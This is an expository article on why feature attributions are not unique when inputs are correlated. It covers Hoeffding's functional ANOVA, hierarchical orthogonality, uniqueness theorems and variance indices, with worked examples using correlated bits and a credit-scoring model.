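# Why feature attributions are not unique when input features are correlated

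## Main effects, interactions and the case of independent inputs

A feature attribution is a number that assigns part of one output of a predictive model to one of the model's inputs, called features. Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. The model gives one applicant 62%, while the average applicant gets 80%, and she wants to know why her estimate is 18 points lower. An attribution method might attribute 11 of those points to her income and 7 to her postcode. Researchers have developed many attribution methods, and Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, observe that users cannot easily tell how the methods relate to each other or which one to choose.

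Income and postcode are correlated, so knowing where the applicant lives tells us something about what she earns. This makes it unclear whether the 7 points belong to the postcode itself or to the income it helps predict, and different methods can give different answers for the same model and applicant. Much of this ambiguity would go away if the features were statistically independent, so that the value of one carried no information about the others. In that case there is a standard way to split up a model, which statisticians usually credit to Wassily Hoeffding. It is the natural place to start because the trouble with correlated features comes from losing particular properties of this split.

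### Averages over random inputs

The model f takes features X1, X2, ..., Xd. Most attributions compare the output for one input with an average of the outputs for many inputs. The reference measure is the probability distribution over inputs used to weight this average. It might describe last year's applicants, the adult population of a country, or an artificial distribution chosen for convenience. If the features are independent under the reference measure, it is called a product measure.

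The expectation E(g) of a function g of the features is its average under the reference measure. The conditional expectation E(g | X1) is the average of g among inputs that share a given value of X1, so it is a function of X1. In the credit example, E(f | income) is the average score of applicants at each level of income, which includes the effect of the postcodes those applicants tend to have.

The covariance of two functions g and h is E(gh) − E(g)E(h), and the functions are uncorrelated when it equals zero. They are orthogonal when E(gh) = 0. The two conditions are equivalent if at least one of the functions has mean zero. The term "orthogonal" comes from geometry, since functions with finite variance behave like vectors with E(gh) as their dot product. Conditional expectation is then an orthogonal projection. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi,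 Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) bases its whole treatment on this fact. E(g | X1) is the function of X1 closest to g in mean squared error, and the remainder g − E(g | X1) is uncorrelated with every function of X1.

### Splitting a model into components

With two features, the split has this form:

f(X1, X2) = f0 + f1(X1) + f2(X2) + f12(X1, X2)

Each term, called a component, is a function of one subset of the features. The constant f0 corresponds to the empty subset. The components f1 and f2 are main effects, which depend on a single feature each. The component f12 is an interaction, which depends on both features jointly. A model with d features has one component for each of the 2^d subsets, so three features give eight components and twenty give just over a million. Statisticians call this decomposition a functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance.

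An interaction is a property of the model, whereas correlation is a property of the inputs. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) stresses that neither implies the other. For example, the model X1 + X2 needs no interaction term, however strongly X1 and X2 are correlated.

The equation above does not fix its own components. Take any function g of X1, add it to the main effect and subtract it from the interaction:

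f = f0 + [f1(X1) + g(X1)] + f2(X2) + [f12(X1, X2) − g(X1)]

Every prediction stays the same, but the main effect of X1 changes. The argument is algebraic and does not use the reference measure, so it holds even when the inputs are independent. In the credit model, one could subtract 5 points from the main effect of every income below some threshold and add them back through the interaction of income and postcode, without changing any applicant's score. The components are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the model and the form of the equation do not determine them uniquely.

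Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how badly this can mislead a reader. They draw one function of two bits in four ways, with different tables for the main effects and the interaction, and the four drawings invite contradictory interpretations. A simple identity shows how that can happen. For bits that take the values 0 and 1,

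X1 AND X2 = X1 + X2 − (X1 OR X2)

One analyst could report that the bits have no main effects and a positive interaction when both are on. Another could report that each bit has a main effect of +1 when it is on, with a negative interaction when at least one is on. Both descriptions of the function would be correct. Lengerich and colleagues also found this problem in additive models with interactions trained on several real datasets. When they put the components into a standard form, the effects changed greatly, and some contradicted the original ones. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes the same difficulty in models that combine many decision trees, where an interaction can absorb a main effect without changing the predictions.

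One might hope to cure this by centring, that is, by requiring every component other than the constant to average to zero. Centring is not enough. Consider the model X1 + X2 + X1·X2, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For any number β,

X1 + X2 + X1·X2 = (1 + β)·X1 + X2 + X1·(X2 − β)

All three terms on the right average to zero for any β. When β = 0, the main effect of X1 is X1 itself, but when β = −1, that main effect is zero and X1 is included in the interaction X1·(X2 + 1). Lengerich and colleagues use a slightly more general version of this rearrangement to remove both main effects, so a model whose main effects appeared to account for two-thirds of its variance becomes a pure interaction.

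### Hoeffding's theorem

A stricter condition works. Each component other than the constant must average to zero over any one of its features while the others stay fixed. In the last example, averaging X1·(X2 − β) over X2 with X1 held fixed gives −β·X1, which is zero for every X1 only if β = 0. The condition also rules out the general shift. If f12 meets it, then f12 − g(X1) averages to −g(X1) over X2, so it fails unless g is zero. Sobol′ (2001) defines the decomposition by this condition, for features spread uniformly and independently between 0 and 1.

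For independent features the condition also yields formulas. Averaging both sides of the two-feature split over everything leaves only the constant, so f0 = E(f). Averaging with X1 held fixed gives

E(f | X1) = f0 + f1(X1) + E(f2 | X1) + E(f12 | X1)

The last term is zero by the condition. The term before it is zero because X2 is independent of X1: knowing X1 does not alter the average of a function of X2, and f2 averages to zero. That leaves f1(X1) = E(f | X1) − E(f), and likewise for f2. The interaction is whatever remains:

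f12(X1, X2) = f − E(f | X1) − E(f | X2) + E(f)

The final E(f) enters with a plus sign because each of the two conditional expectations already contains the constant, so that subtracting both of them removes it once too often. With more features the same correction repeats at every level. For a subset S of the features, the component is

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · E(f | X_T), summed over all subsets T of S

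where X_T stands for the features in T, |S| is the number of features in S, and conditioning on the empty subset gives plain E(f). This is an inclusion-exclusion formula. Hoeffding's theorem, which Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, restate in modern notation, holds that for independent features and any f with finite variance these components add up to f, that they are the only ones to satisfy the zero-average condition, and that each is orthogonal to every other.

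The orthogonality takes one more step. Pick two different components. At least one feature, say Xj, belongs to one of them and not to the other. Hold all the remaining features fixed and average the product of the two components over Xj. The component without Xj does not change, so it comes outside the average as a constant factor, and the component with Xj averages to zero. Hence the product averages to zero for every setting of the remaining features, and so it does overall. Since all components except the constant have mean zero, they are uncorrelated, and the variance of f has no cross terms:

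Var(f) = sum of Var(f_S) over all non-empty subsets S

Independence removed f2 from the formula for f1 and guaranteed that the average over Xj uses the same weights whatever values the other features take. Neither holds when features are correlated, so the inclusion-exclusion formula no longer isolates the components. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove a near-converse. Excluding cases where separate groups of features have some information exactly in common, the components are mutually uncorrelated for every model only if the features are independent.

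The history helps explain why independence seemed a harmless assumption for so long. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces the analysis of variance to a 1923 paper by Ronald Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie, for experiments that include every combination of a few factor settings, and credits Hoeffding with extending it to general functions in 1948. Hoeffding's 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studies U-statistics, which are averages of a function over all selections of a given size from a sample, such as the mean difference between pairs of observations. But according to *Wassily Hoeffding*, the memoir by Nicholas Fisher and Willem van Zwet, he introduced the decomposition of an arbitrary function only in a 1961 paper that he never published. Ilya Sobol′ arrived at the same decomposition in 1969 through numerical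 integration, and Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, used a version of it to prove that a popular estimate of a statistic's variance tends to be too high. For Hoeffding, and for Efron and Stein, the inputs were separate observations in a sample, which are independent if the sampling is done properly. The features of a credit model, such as income and address, describe the same person, so there is no reason to expect them to be independent.

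### Two fair bits

A model that computes the AND of two independent fair bits, X1 and X2, outputs 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each of the four input combinations has probability 1/4, and only one gives an output of 1, so f0 = E(f) = 1/4.

If X1 = 1, the output equals X2, which is 1 with probability 1/2, so E(f | X1 = 1) = 1/2. If X1 = 0, the output is always 0. Subtracting the constant, 1/4, gives a main effect of +1/4 when X1 = 1 and −1/4 when X1 = 0. By symmetry, X2 has the same main effect. The interaction is the output minus the constant and both main effects. At (1, 1), for example, it is 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/4.

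| X1 | X2 | Output | Constant | Main effect of X1 | Main effect of X2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 |

The last four columns of every row add up to the output. In the interaction column, the two entries that share a value of X1 sum to zero, as do the two that share a value of X2, so the column satisfies the zero-average condition. The row-by-row product of any two of the last three columns is 1/16 in two rows and −1/16 in the other two. These products average zero, so the components are uncorrelated. Each of the three columns has variance 1/16. The output is 1 with probability 1/4, so its variance is 1/4 · 3/4 = 3/16, the sum of the three component variances.

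The interaction is positive when the bits agree and negative when they differ, which is the pattern of exclusive or (XOR) with its sign reversed. Lengerich and colleagues point out that OR has the same interaction as AND, up to sign. For OR, the constant is 3/4, the main effects are again ±1/4, and the interaction is +1/4 when the bits differ and −1/4 when they agree. The two analysts who disagreed about AND would now have to report the same components.

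The table does not yet give an attribution. For the input (1, 1), the output exceeds its average by 3/4. Each main effect contributes 1/4, and the interaction between the two bits contributes the remaining 1/4. An attribution method has to either report the interaction separately or divide it between the bits. SHAP, probably the best-known attribution method, divides it equally when the features are independent.

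The zero-average condition is also a convention, though a well-motivated one. Lengerich and colleagues defend it because it leaves as little variance as possible to the interactions, so a feature gets sole credit for everything it can explain on its own. In the AND example, the constant and main effects together give −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 for the four rows, and no other sum of a function of X1 and a function of X2 comes closer to the true outputs in mean squared error. *On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) describes a general family of decompositions that includes Hoeffding's and also "anchored" ones, which set a feature to a fixed value where Hoeffding's averages over it. Anchored at (0, 0), AND has no main effects, only an interaction. Anchored at (1, 1), it has a constant of 1, a main effect of −1 for each bit that is off, and an interaction of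 +1 when both are off.

Kuo and colleagues also prove a limit to this freedom. If f can be written without any term that depends jointly on a given group of features, then every decomposition in their family gives zero for the component of that group and of every larger group that contains it. The convention affects the size of the main effects, but no convention in the family can add an interaction to a model that is a sum of one-feature functions. No convention can remove the interaction from AND either, because f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) is zero for any sum of one-feature functions and 1 for AND.

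Engineers who study computer simulations measure importance with Sobol′ indices, which are computed from the component variances. A feature's lower index is the variance of its main effect, and its upper index adds the variance of every interaction that includes the feature. In the AND example, the lower index of either bit is one third of the total variance, and the upper index is two thirds. Statisticians also use this kind of decomposition to build generalized additive models, which contain only main effects, or main effects and a few chosen pairwise interactions, so that a person can plot and inspect every component.

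## Hierarchical orthogonality: the condition that makes effects unique when inputs are correlated

Suppose the two bits in the AND example usually agree. Both are 0 with probability 0.4, both are 1 with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed combinations has probability 0.1. Each bit still equals 1 with probability 0.5, but the correlation between them is now 0.6. One could produce such bits by flipping a fair coin for X1, then copying the result to X2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise flipping a second fair coin for X2.

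An analyst can still apply Hoeffding's inclusion-exclusion formula. The average output is 0.4. When X1 = 1, X2 is also 1 with probability 0.8, so E(f | X1 = 1) = 0.8. When X1 = 0, the output is always 0. The formula therefore gives X1 a main effect of +0.4 when it is 1 and −0.4 when it is 0, and X2 has the same main effects. The remaining "interaction" is 0.4 at (0, 0), −0.4 at the two mixed combinations and −0.2 at (1, 1).

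These pieces add up to the output for every input, but the last one, the "interaction", still contains a main effect of X1. It averages −0.24 among inputs with X1 = 1 (−0.2 in 80% of cases and −0.4 in the other 20%) and +0.24 among inputs with X1 = 0. This leftover effect has the opposite sign to the main effect that the formula gave for X1. It arises because X2 tends to be 1 when X1 is 1, so E(f | X1 = 1) includes some of the effect of X2. Likewise, E(f | X2 = 1) includes some of the effect of X1, and the interaction has to cancel the excess.

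The error is clearer for a model that outputs X1 and does not use X2. Since E(f | X2 = 1) = 0.8 and E(f) = 0.5, the formula gives X2 a main effect of +0.3 or −0.3. It also gives an "interaction" that depends only on X2 and cancels this main effect.

Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, locates the problem in one term. If the interaction averages to zero given X1, then

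E(f | X1) = f0 + f1(X1) + E(f2(X2) | X1)

The last term is zero when X1 and X2 are independent. When they are correlated, it is generally nonzero, so each main effect depends on the other.

### The condition and the AND example

For independent features, each component had to average to zero over any one of its features while the others stayed fixed. With correlated features there are two ways to take that average. One could weight the values of X2 by how common they are overall, or by how common they are among inputs with the given value of X1. Hierarchical orthogonality uses the latter weights. For every non-empty subset S and every feature Xj in S, it requires

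E(f_S | the features in S other than Xj) = 0

Equivalently, each component other than the constant must have mean zero and be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller subset of its features. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) prove the equivalence in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*. If f_S averages to zero given the other features in S, then multiplying it by any function of those features leaves the average at zero. Conversely, if the conditional average is not zero, then f_S is correlated with it, because the mean of their product equals the mean of the conditional average squared, which is positive. The conditional average is a function of a smaller subset, so this violates the requirement.

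The condition is "hierarchical" because it applies only to pairs of components where one component's subset of inputs contains the other's. Components that satisfy it and add up to the model are the model's Hoeffding effects under the chosen reference measure.

Solving the AND example takes two equations. A function of a fair bit that averages to zero must equal some number when the bit is 1 and minus that number when it is 0. Let the main effect of X1 be ±a and that of X2 be ±b. Given X1 = 1, the main effect of X2 averages 0.8b − 0.2b = 0.6b. Since E(f | X1 = 1) − E(f) = 0.4, and the same holds with the features swapped,

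a + 0.6b = 0.4
b + 0.6a = 0.4

The only solution is a = b = 0.25. The interaction is the output minus the constant and both main effects.

| X1 | X2 | Probability | Output | Constant | Main effect of X1 | Main effect of X2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
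| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.1 |

Each main effect averages to zero because each bit is fair. Given X1 = 1, the interaction averages 0.8 · 0.1 − 0.2 · 0.4 = 0. It also averages to zero given X1 = 0 or either value of X2, so it no longer contains a main effect. The two main effects are correlated, which the condition allows because neither of the subsets {X1} and {X2} contains the other.

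Correlation moves 0.15 from the interaction to the constant, but the main effects are the same as for independent bits because the example is symmetric. In less symmetric examples, the main effects change too.

One cannot solve for X1's main effect first and then X2's, because each equation contains both unknowns. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) notes more generally that, under dependence, there is no recursive formula for the components. Chastaing and colleagues instead solve the two-feature case by alternating between the two equations. Hoeffding's formula takes only the first step for each feature, which in the AND example gives 0.4 for X1. Putting that value into the equation for X2 gives 0.4 − 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.16. Returning to X1 gives 0.4 − 0.6 · 0.16 = 0.304, then 0.218 for X2 and 0.269 for X1, and both sequences converge to 0.25.

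Each component must be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller subset of its features, including nonlinear functions, and it is easy to check too few of them. Chastaing and colleagues make this mistake in one of their examples. For the model X1 + X2 + X1·X2 with positively correlated features of mean zero, they give X1 and X2 as the main effects and X1·X2 − E(X1·X2) as the interaction. That interaction is uncorrelated with X1 and with X2. But the condition also requires it to average 0 at every value of X1, and when X1 = 0 it equals −E(X1·X2), which is −0.32 for their inputs. The true main effects must therefore include nonlinear terms, and the true interaction has less variance than they calculate. Their simulation is consistent with this. It put the interaction's share of the variance at 17%, against 22% from their calculation, though they attributed the gap to estimation error.

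### Why there is only one solution for two features

Suppose two sets of components both satisfy hierarchical orthogonality and both add up to f. The differences between corresponding components, d0, d1, d2 and d12, add up to zero and still satisfy the condition.

Averaging over everything shows that d0 = 0. This leaves d12 = −(d1 + d2). But d12 is uncorrelated with every function of X1 and every function of X2, so it is uncorrelated with d1 + d2, and hence with itself. A function with mean zero that is uncorrelated with itself is zero. The two interactions therefore agree, and

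d1(X1) + d2(X2) = 0

So d1(X1) = −d2(X2), and we can compute this quantity from X1 alone or from X2 alone. If the features share no such quantity except constants, then d1 is constant. Since d1 also averages to zero, d1 and d2 are both zero.

The argument breaks down if X2 is a copy of X1, because then one can move any function from one main effect to the other. The strength of the dependence is therefore important. Define the maximal correlation r as the largest correlation between any function of X1 and any function of X2. For any centred functions d1 and d2,

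E[(d1 + d2)²] ≥ (1 − r) · (E[d1²] + E[d2²])

If r is below 1, the left side can be zero only if both functions are zero. For the two bits, r is 0.6. The inequality also guarantees that f has a best approximation among sums of one-feature functions, and that this approximation splits into main effects in only one way. The remainder is the interaction. When r is close to 1, two large main effects can almost cancel, so tiny changes in the model can produce large changes in its main effects.

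### The uniqueness theorems

With more than two features, a similar inequality must hold for all 2^d components at once. Several theorems guarantee this under different assumptions about the inputs.

Ferrere and colleagues trace hierarchical orthogonality to the statistician Charles Stone's paper *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products* (1994). Stone was studying how fast one can learn an unknown function from data, not how to explain trained models. He showed that the rate depends on how many features the function's terms may combine. If each term has at most d features and smoothness p, the error shrinks like n^(−p/(2p + d)) as the sample size n grows. With p = 2, a thousandfold increase in data divides the error by about 16 when every term has one feature, but by less than 3 when terms may combine ten.

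Stone, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Polynomial Splines and their Tensor Products in Extended Linear Modeling*, state the assumption behind the decomposition. Each feature ranges over a bounded interval, and the joint density stays between two positive constants on the whole box of possible values, so no combination of feature values within the box can be impossible or arbitrarily rare. Under this assumption, they call the decomposition "essentially unique", meaning that two solutions can differ only on a set of inputs with probability zero.

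According to Ferrere and colleagues, Giles Hooker used the same condition as a constraint in an optimisation problem in 2007. His method chooses all the components together to minimise the mean squared difference between their sum and f, subject to hierarchical orthogonality. The minimum is zero because the component for the full set of features can absorb any remainder. Hooker called the result the generalized functional ANOVA and applied it to models with correlated inputs. His theorem, in Bénard's version, also assumes that the inputs lie in a box and that their density stays between two positive constants.

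Real features often have no fixed bounds, and bits have no density on an interval. Chastaing and colleagues replace the box with a comparison between the actual distribution and an independent one. For every split of the features into two groups, the joint density must be at least a positive constant M times the product of the two groups' densities. Dependence may therefore make a combination rarer than it would be if the groups were independent, but only by a bounded factor.

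The two bits satisfy this with M = 0.4, since each mixed combination has probability 0.1 rather than 0.25. For two continuous features, Chastaing and colleagues show that the assumption is equivalent to drawing the features independently with probability M, and otherwise drawing them from some other joint distribution with the same individual distributions. The coin-flipping recipe for the bits has this form.

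Their proof yields an inequality like the one for two features, but the guarantee weakens as the number of components grows. The factor 1 − r becomes δ^(k − 1), where k is the number of components and δ = 1 − √(1 − M). For M = 0.4, δ is about 0.23. Three features have eight components, so the exponent is already seven. Most models will do better than this worst-case bound, but components can be unique and still be hard to determine precisely.

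Surprisingly, the condition excludes the bivariate Gaussian distribution with non-zero correlation. If the correlation is positive, the ratio of the joint density to the density under independence approaches zero as X1 becomes very high and X2 very low, so no positive M works.

Il Idrissi and colleagues (2025) cover this case under two assumptions, neither of which involves a density. One, "non-perfect functional dependence," means that the only information two groups of features have exactly in common is what their shared features carry. This rules out features that can be calculated from others, such as a total listed alongside its parts.

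"Non-degenerate stochastic dependence" means, roughly, that groups of features are not too strongly dependent beyond the features they share. For each pair of groups, Il Idrissi and colleagues take the largest correlation between a function of one group and a function of the other, after removing what depends only on the shared features. They put the negatives of these correlations in a matrix with ones on its diagonal and assume the matrix is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. For two features, this means that the maximal correlation is below 1. The maximal correlation of a bivariate Gaussian is the absolute value of its ordinary correlation, so a Gaussian pair meets the condition unless its correlation is 1 or −1.

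Il Idrissi and colleagues describe both assumptions as fairly reasonable, but the matrix assumption is demanding with three features. If each pair of features has the same maximal correlation, positive definiteness requires that correlation to be below 0.5. Suppose the AND example has a third bit, and that with probability 0.6 all three bits are copies of one coin flip and otherwise they are independent. Each pair again has a correlation of 0.6, so the matrix is not positive definite. Yet all eight combinations have positive probability, so the theorem of Chastaing and colleagues applies and the decomposition is unique. Each theorem covers distributions that the other does not. Both give sufficient conditions, and a distribution that fails one may still have unique Hoeffding effects.

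### Perpendicular and oblique projection

The difference between Hoeffding's formula and hierarchical orthogonality can be pictured geometrically, and for two bits the picture is exact. The centred functions of X1 form a line through the origin, and those of X2 form another. The cosine of the angle between the lines is the correlation, so the lines are perpendicular when the bits are independent and about 53 degrees apart when the correlation is 0.6.

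Removing the constant and the interaction from AND leaves a point in the plane of these two lines. To reach it, we move 0.25 along the X1 line and then 0.25 parallel to the X2 line. These distances are the main effects.

Conditional expectation instead drops a perpendicular from the point to the X1 line, which lands at 0.4. The main effect of X1 comes from an oblique projection, which moves the point parallel to the X2 line until it reaches the X1 line. When the two lines are at right angles, both projections land in the same place because the perpendicular to one line is parallel to the other. When the angle is acute, the perpendicular lands too far out, and adding the perpendicular projections onto the two lines overshoots the point.

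Il Idrissi and colleagues use oblique projections to correct the inclusion-exclusion formula for any number of features. They replace each conditional expectation E(f | X_T) with an oblique projection, which equals the sum of the components of all subsets of T. In the AND example, the conditional expectations for X1 = 1 and X1 = 0 are 0.8 and 0, while the projections are 0.65 and 0.15. With the projections, the formula gives an interaction of 1 − 0.65 − 0.65 + 0.4 = 0.1 at (1, 1), as in the table. Il Idrissi and colleagues also prove that the original formula, with conditional expectations, is correct for every model only if the features are independent.

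However, oblique projections are harder to calculate. One can estimate E(f | X1) by averaging outputs over inputs with similar values of X1, but the oblique version has no equally simple average. Il Idrissi and colleagues call estimation the first main challenge for their method. Other researchers have since developed explicit formulas and algorithms.

### Variance no longer splits cleanly

Under hierarchical orthogonality, variance splits less cleanly among the components than it does when features are independent, because some components can still be correlated. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) sets out which components remain uncorrelated when there are three features. Each main effect is uncorrelated with the pairwise interactions that include its feature, and every main effect and pairwise interaction is uncorrelated with the three-way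 interaction. That accounts for 12 of the 21 pairs of non-constant components. The other nine pairs, which may be correlated, consist of two main effects, two pairwise interactions, or a main effect and the interaction of the other two features.

The model's variance therefore includes covariances between components. Il Idrissi and colleagues split each component's contribution to this variance into two parts. The structural contribution is the component's own variance. The correlative contribution is the sum of its covariances with all components whose subsets neither contain its subset nor lie within it. Summed over all components, the two contributions equal the total variance.

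In the model X1 + X2, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5. The main effects are X1 and X2, and there is no interaction. The variance of the model is 1 + 1 − 2 · 0.5 = 1. Each feature has a structural contribution of 1 and a correlative contribution of −0.5, for a net contribution of 0.5. On structural contributions alone, each feature would account for 100% of the variance, and the two together for 200%, because structural contributions ignore the features' tendency to offset each other.

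Chastaing and colleagues add each input's structural and correlative contributions and divide by the total variance. The indices sum to 1, but they can be negative, so they are not shares in the usual sense. In the model 2·X1 + X2 with a correlation of −0.8, the total variance is 4 + 1 − 3.2 = 1.8. The net contribution of X1 is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, or 133% of the total, and that of X2 is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, or −33%. An increase of 1 in X2 still always raises the output by 1. Its index is negative because X2 tends to dampen the variation that comes from X1. Reporting the structural and correlative parts separately makes this visible.

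These indices also rely on a convention for dividing covariance. The variance of X1 + X2 contains twice the covariance of X1 and X2, and the indices give half of this to each feature, although the decomposition does not require an equal split.

In the correlated AND example, each main effect contributes 0.0625 structurally and 0.0375 correlatively, and the interaction contributes 0.04. The total is 0.24, which is the variance of an output that equals 1 with probability 0.4. The components from Hoeffding's original formula have variances of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.112, which sum to 0.432, or 180% of the output's variance. Chastaing and colleagues saw the same kind of excess in the simulation described above. The classical first-order indices, which divide the variance of E(f | X1) or E(f | X2) by the total variance, were 0.64 and 0.65, so they summed to 1.29 even without the interaction. Chastaing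 and colleagues' own indices for the two features were 0.42 and 0.41.

Changing the features can restore a clean split of the variance. Chastaing and colleagues describe an earlier method that keeps the first feature and replaces each later one with the part that the earlier ones do not predict. For Gaussian features in the model X1 + X2, again with a correlation of −0.5, starting with X1 assigns 25% of the variance to X1 and 75% to what remains of X2. Starting with X2 assigns 25% to X2 and 75% to what remains of X1. The variances add up to the total, but the split depends on the order of the features, and the new features are no longer the ones that the model uses.

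Il Idrissi and colleagues offer a second accounting, which they call organic. It computes each component's share of the variance in a version of the inputs with the same individual distributions but no dependence. For AND these shares are one third each, which they rescale to 0.08 each. Dependence gets separate numbers, based on the distance between the perpendicular and oblique projections. For each main effect the two projections differ by 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, with a variance of 0.0225. These numbers isolate dependence, since they are zero for every model only when the features are independent. But the three values of 0.08 already add up to the total variance of 0.24, so the dependence numbers are in addition to that total.

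### The condition is a choice

The theorems show that hierarchical orthogonality singles out one decomposition, but not that it is the right condition to impose. Il Idrissi and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark on their construction. They build the decomposition from small subsets to large ones, and at each stage they have to choose a complement, which is a set of functions that supplies everything the smaller subsets cannot express, with no overlap. They choose the complement that is perpendicular to the functions already covered, but other complements would also work and could give a different decomposition.

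Two alternative decompositions of AND are already familiar. One ignores the correlation and uses the Hoeffding effects for independent fair bits. The other is anchored at (0, 0). Each is the only decomposition that satisfies its own conditions, and both add up to the same outputs.

| Decomposition of AND | Constant | Main effects | Interaction when bits agree | Interaction when bits differ | Mean squared error without the interaction |
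|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical orthogonality, actual distribution | 0.4 | ±0.25 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.04 |
| Hoeffding effects for independent bits | 0.25 | ±0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Anchored at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1) | 0 | 0.4 |

The last column, which uses the actual, correlated distribution, contains the main argument for hierarchical orthogonality. On their own, the constant and main effects in the first row best describe the model on the inputs it actually gets. With two features this is always true, because the interaction is uncorrelated with every sum of one-feature functions. An interaction then represents only the part of the model that functions of its separate features cannot capture. Bénard connects this with statisticians' reluctance principle, which is to use an interaction only when simpler terms are not enough. If a model is a sum of one-feature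 functions, all its interactions are zero, because the centred functions already satisfy the condition and the decomposition is unique. Hoeffding's formula lacks this property under correlation, since it gave an interaction to the model that outputs X1.

The alternatives also satisfy the reluctance principle. Both belong to the family that Kuo and colleagues describe, so they too give no interactions to a sum of one-feature functions. Hierarchical orthogonality differs from them in how well its lower-order terms fit under the actual distribution, which matters less to some readers than to others. In the AND example, the constant and main effects predict −0.1 for (0, 0) and 0.9 for (1, 1), close to the true outputs of 0 and 1. For the mixed combinations they predict 0.4, when the true output is 0. The fit is good for common inputs partly because it is poor for rare ones, so the main effects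 will often badly describe the case of someone with an unusual combination of features.

A good fit can also obscure how the model works. Consider the product X1·X2, where the features are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The model only uses the features together, yet its Hoeffding effects include a main effect of 0.4·(X1² − 1) for X1 and a matching one for X2. When X1 is far from zero, X2 tends to have the same sign, so the product tends to be large, and a function of X1 alone can predict part of it. The two main effects together account for 64% of the variance. They fairly describe how the output varies across the population, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the model treats X1 separately from X2.

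With three or more features, the main effects are not always the best approximation by one-feature functions. An interaction is uncorrelated with functions of its own features, but other features may still predict it. Suppose X2 and X3 are independent fair bits, and a model outputs 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. A third bit, X1, matches the output 95% of the time, although the model does not use it. All eight combinations of the bits are possible, so the Hoeffding effects are unique. They consist of a constant of 1/2 and an interaction of X2 and X3, and every main effect is zero. But a function of X1 alone would explain 81% of the output's variance. In this example the condition assigns no effect to a feature that the model ignores, which many people would prefer to a better fit.

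## When two features carry the same information: where uniqueness fails

The uniqueness proof for two features assumed that X1 and X2 have no quantity in common except constants. Suppose instead that some non-constant function g(X1) always equals a function h(X2). We can then subtract the mean from each function, add the centred g(X1) to the main effect of X1, and subtract the centred h(X2) from the main effect of X2. The changes cancel for every input and both main effects still average to zero, so the new decomposition is as valid as the old one.

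The proof also works in the other direction, so the main effects of two features are unique if and only if no non-constant function of X1 equals a function of X2 with probability one.

When the criterion fails, only the division of the main effects between the two features is undetermined. The interaction and the total of the two main effects are still unique, because the first half of the proof did not need the assumption. That total plus the constant is still the best additive approximation, the sum of one-feature functions closest to the model in mean squared error.

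When features can take infinitely many values, the maximal correlation can equal 1 even though no two functions match exactly. Some models then have no decomposition of this kind, but any decomposition that exists is unique.

### A duplicated feature

Let X1 and X2 be two records of the same fair bit, and let the model output X1. For any number α, the main effects

α·(X1 − 1/2) and (1 − α)·(X2 − 1/2)

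add up to the output minus its average. At the input (1, 1) there is 1/2 to divide. Setting α = 1 gives all of it to X1, α = 0 gives all of it to X2, and α = 3 gives 1.5 to X1 and −1 to X2. All of these satisfy hierarchical orthogonality. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, use the same pair of bits and call the decision between them an arbitrary "attribution choice".

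The decomposition depends only on the model's outputs on the support, the set of input combinations that have positive probability or density. On this support, X1, X2, X1 AND X2, and X1 OR X2 are all the same function, so the decomposition can't show that the model uses X1 and never reads X2. An analyst who wants to tell these functions apart has to read the code or run the model on combinations that never occur.

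Exact copies of a feature are easy to find and delete, but partial overlap is harder to spot. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions before photographing them. If a model takes both the photograph and a yes/no field for "mark present" as inputs, the photograph already shows what the field records. The field's entire effect could therefore be attributed to the photograph, although the field contains too little information to account for most of what the photograph shows.

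### Two squares

Now let the point (X1, X2) be uniform on two squares, [0, 1] × [0, 1] and [2, 3] × [2, 3], with probability 1/2 for each. This might happen if a laboratory pooled two measurements from two hospitals whose instruments are on different scales. Within each square, the features are independent and each has variance 1/12. The difference between the squares adds 1 to each variance, making it 13/12, and produces all of the covariance, which is 1. The correlation is therefore 1/(13/12) = 12/13, or about 0.92.

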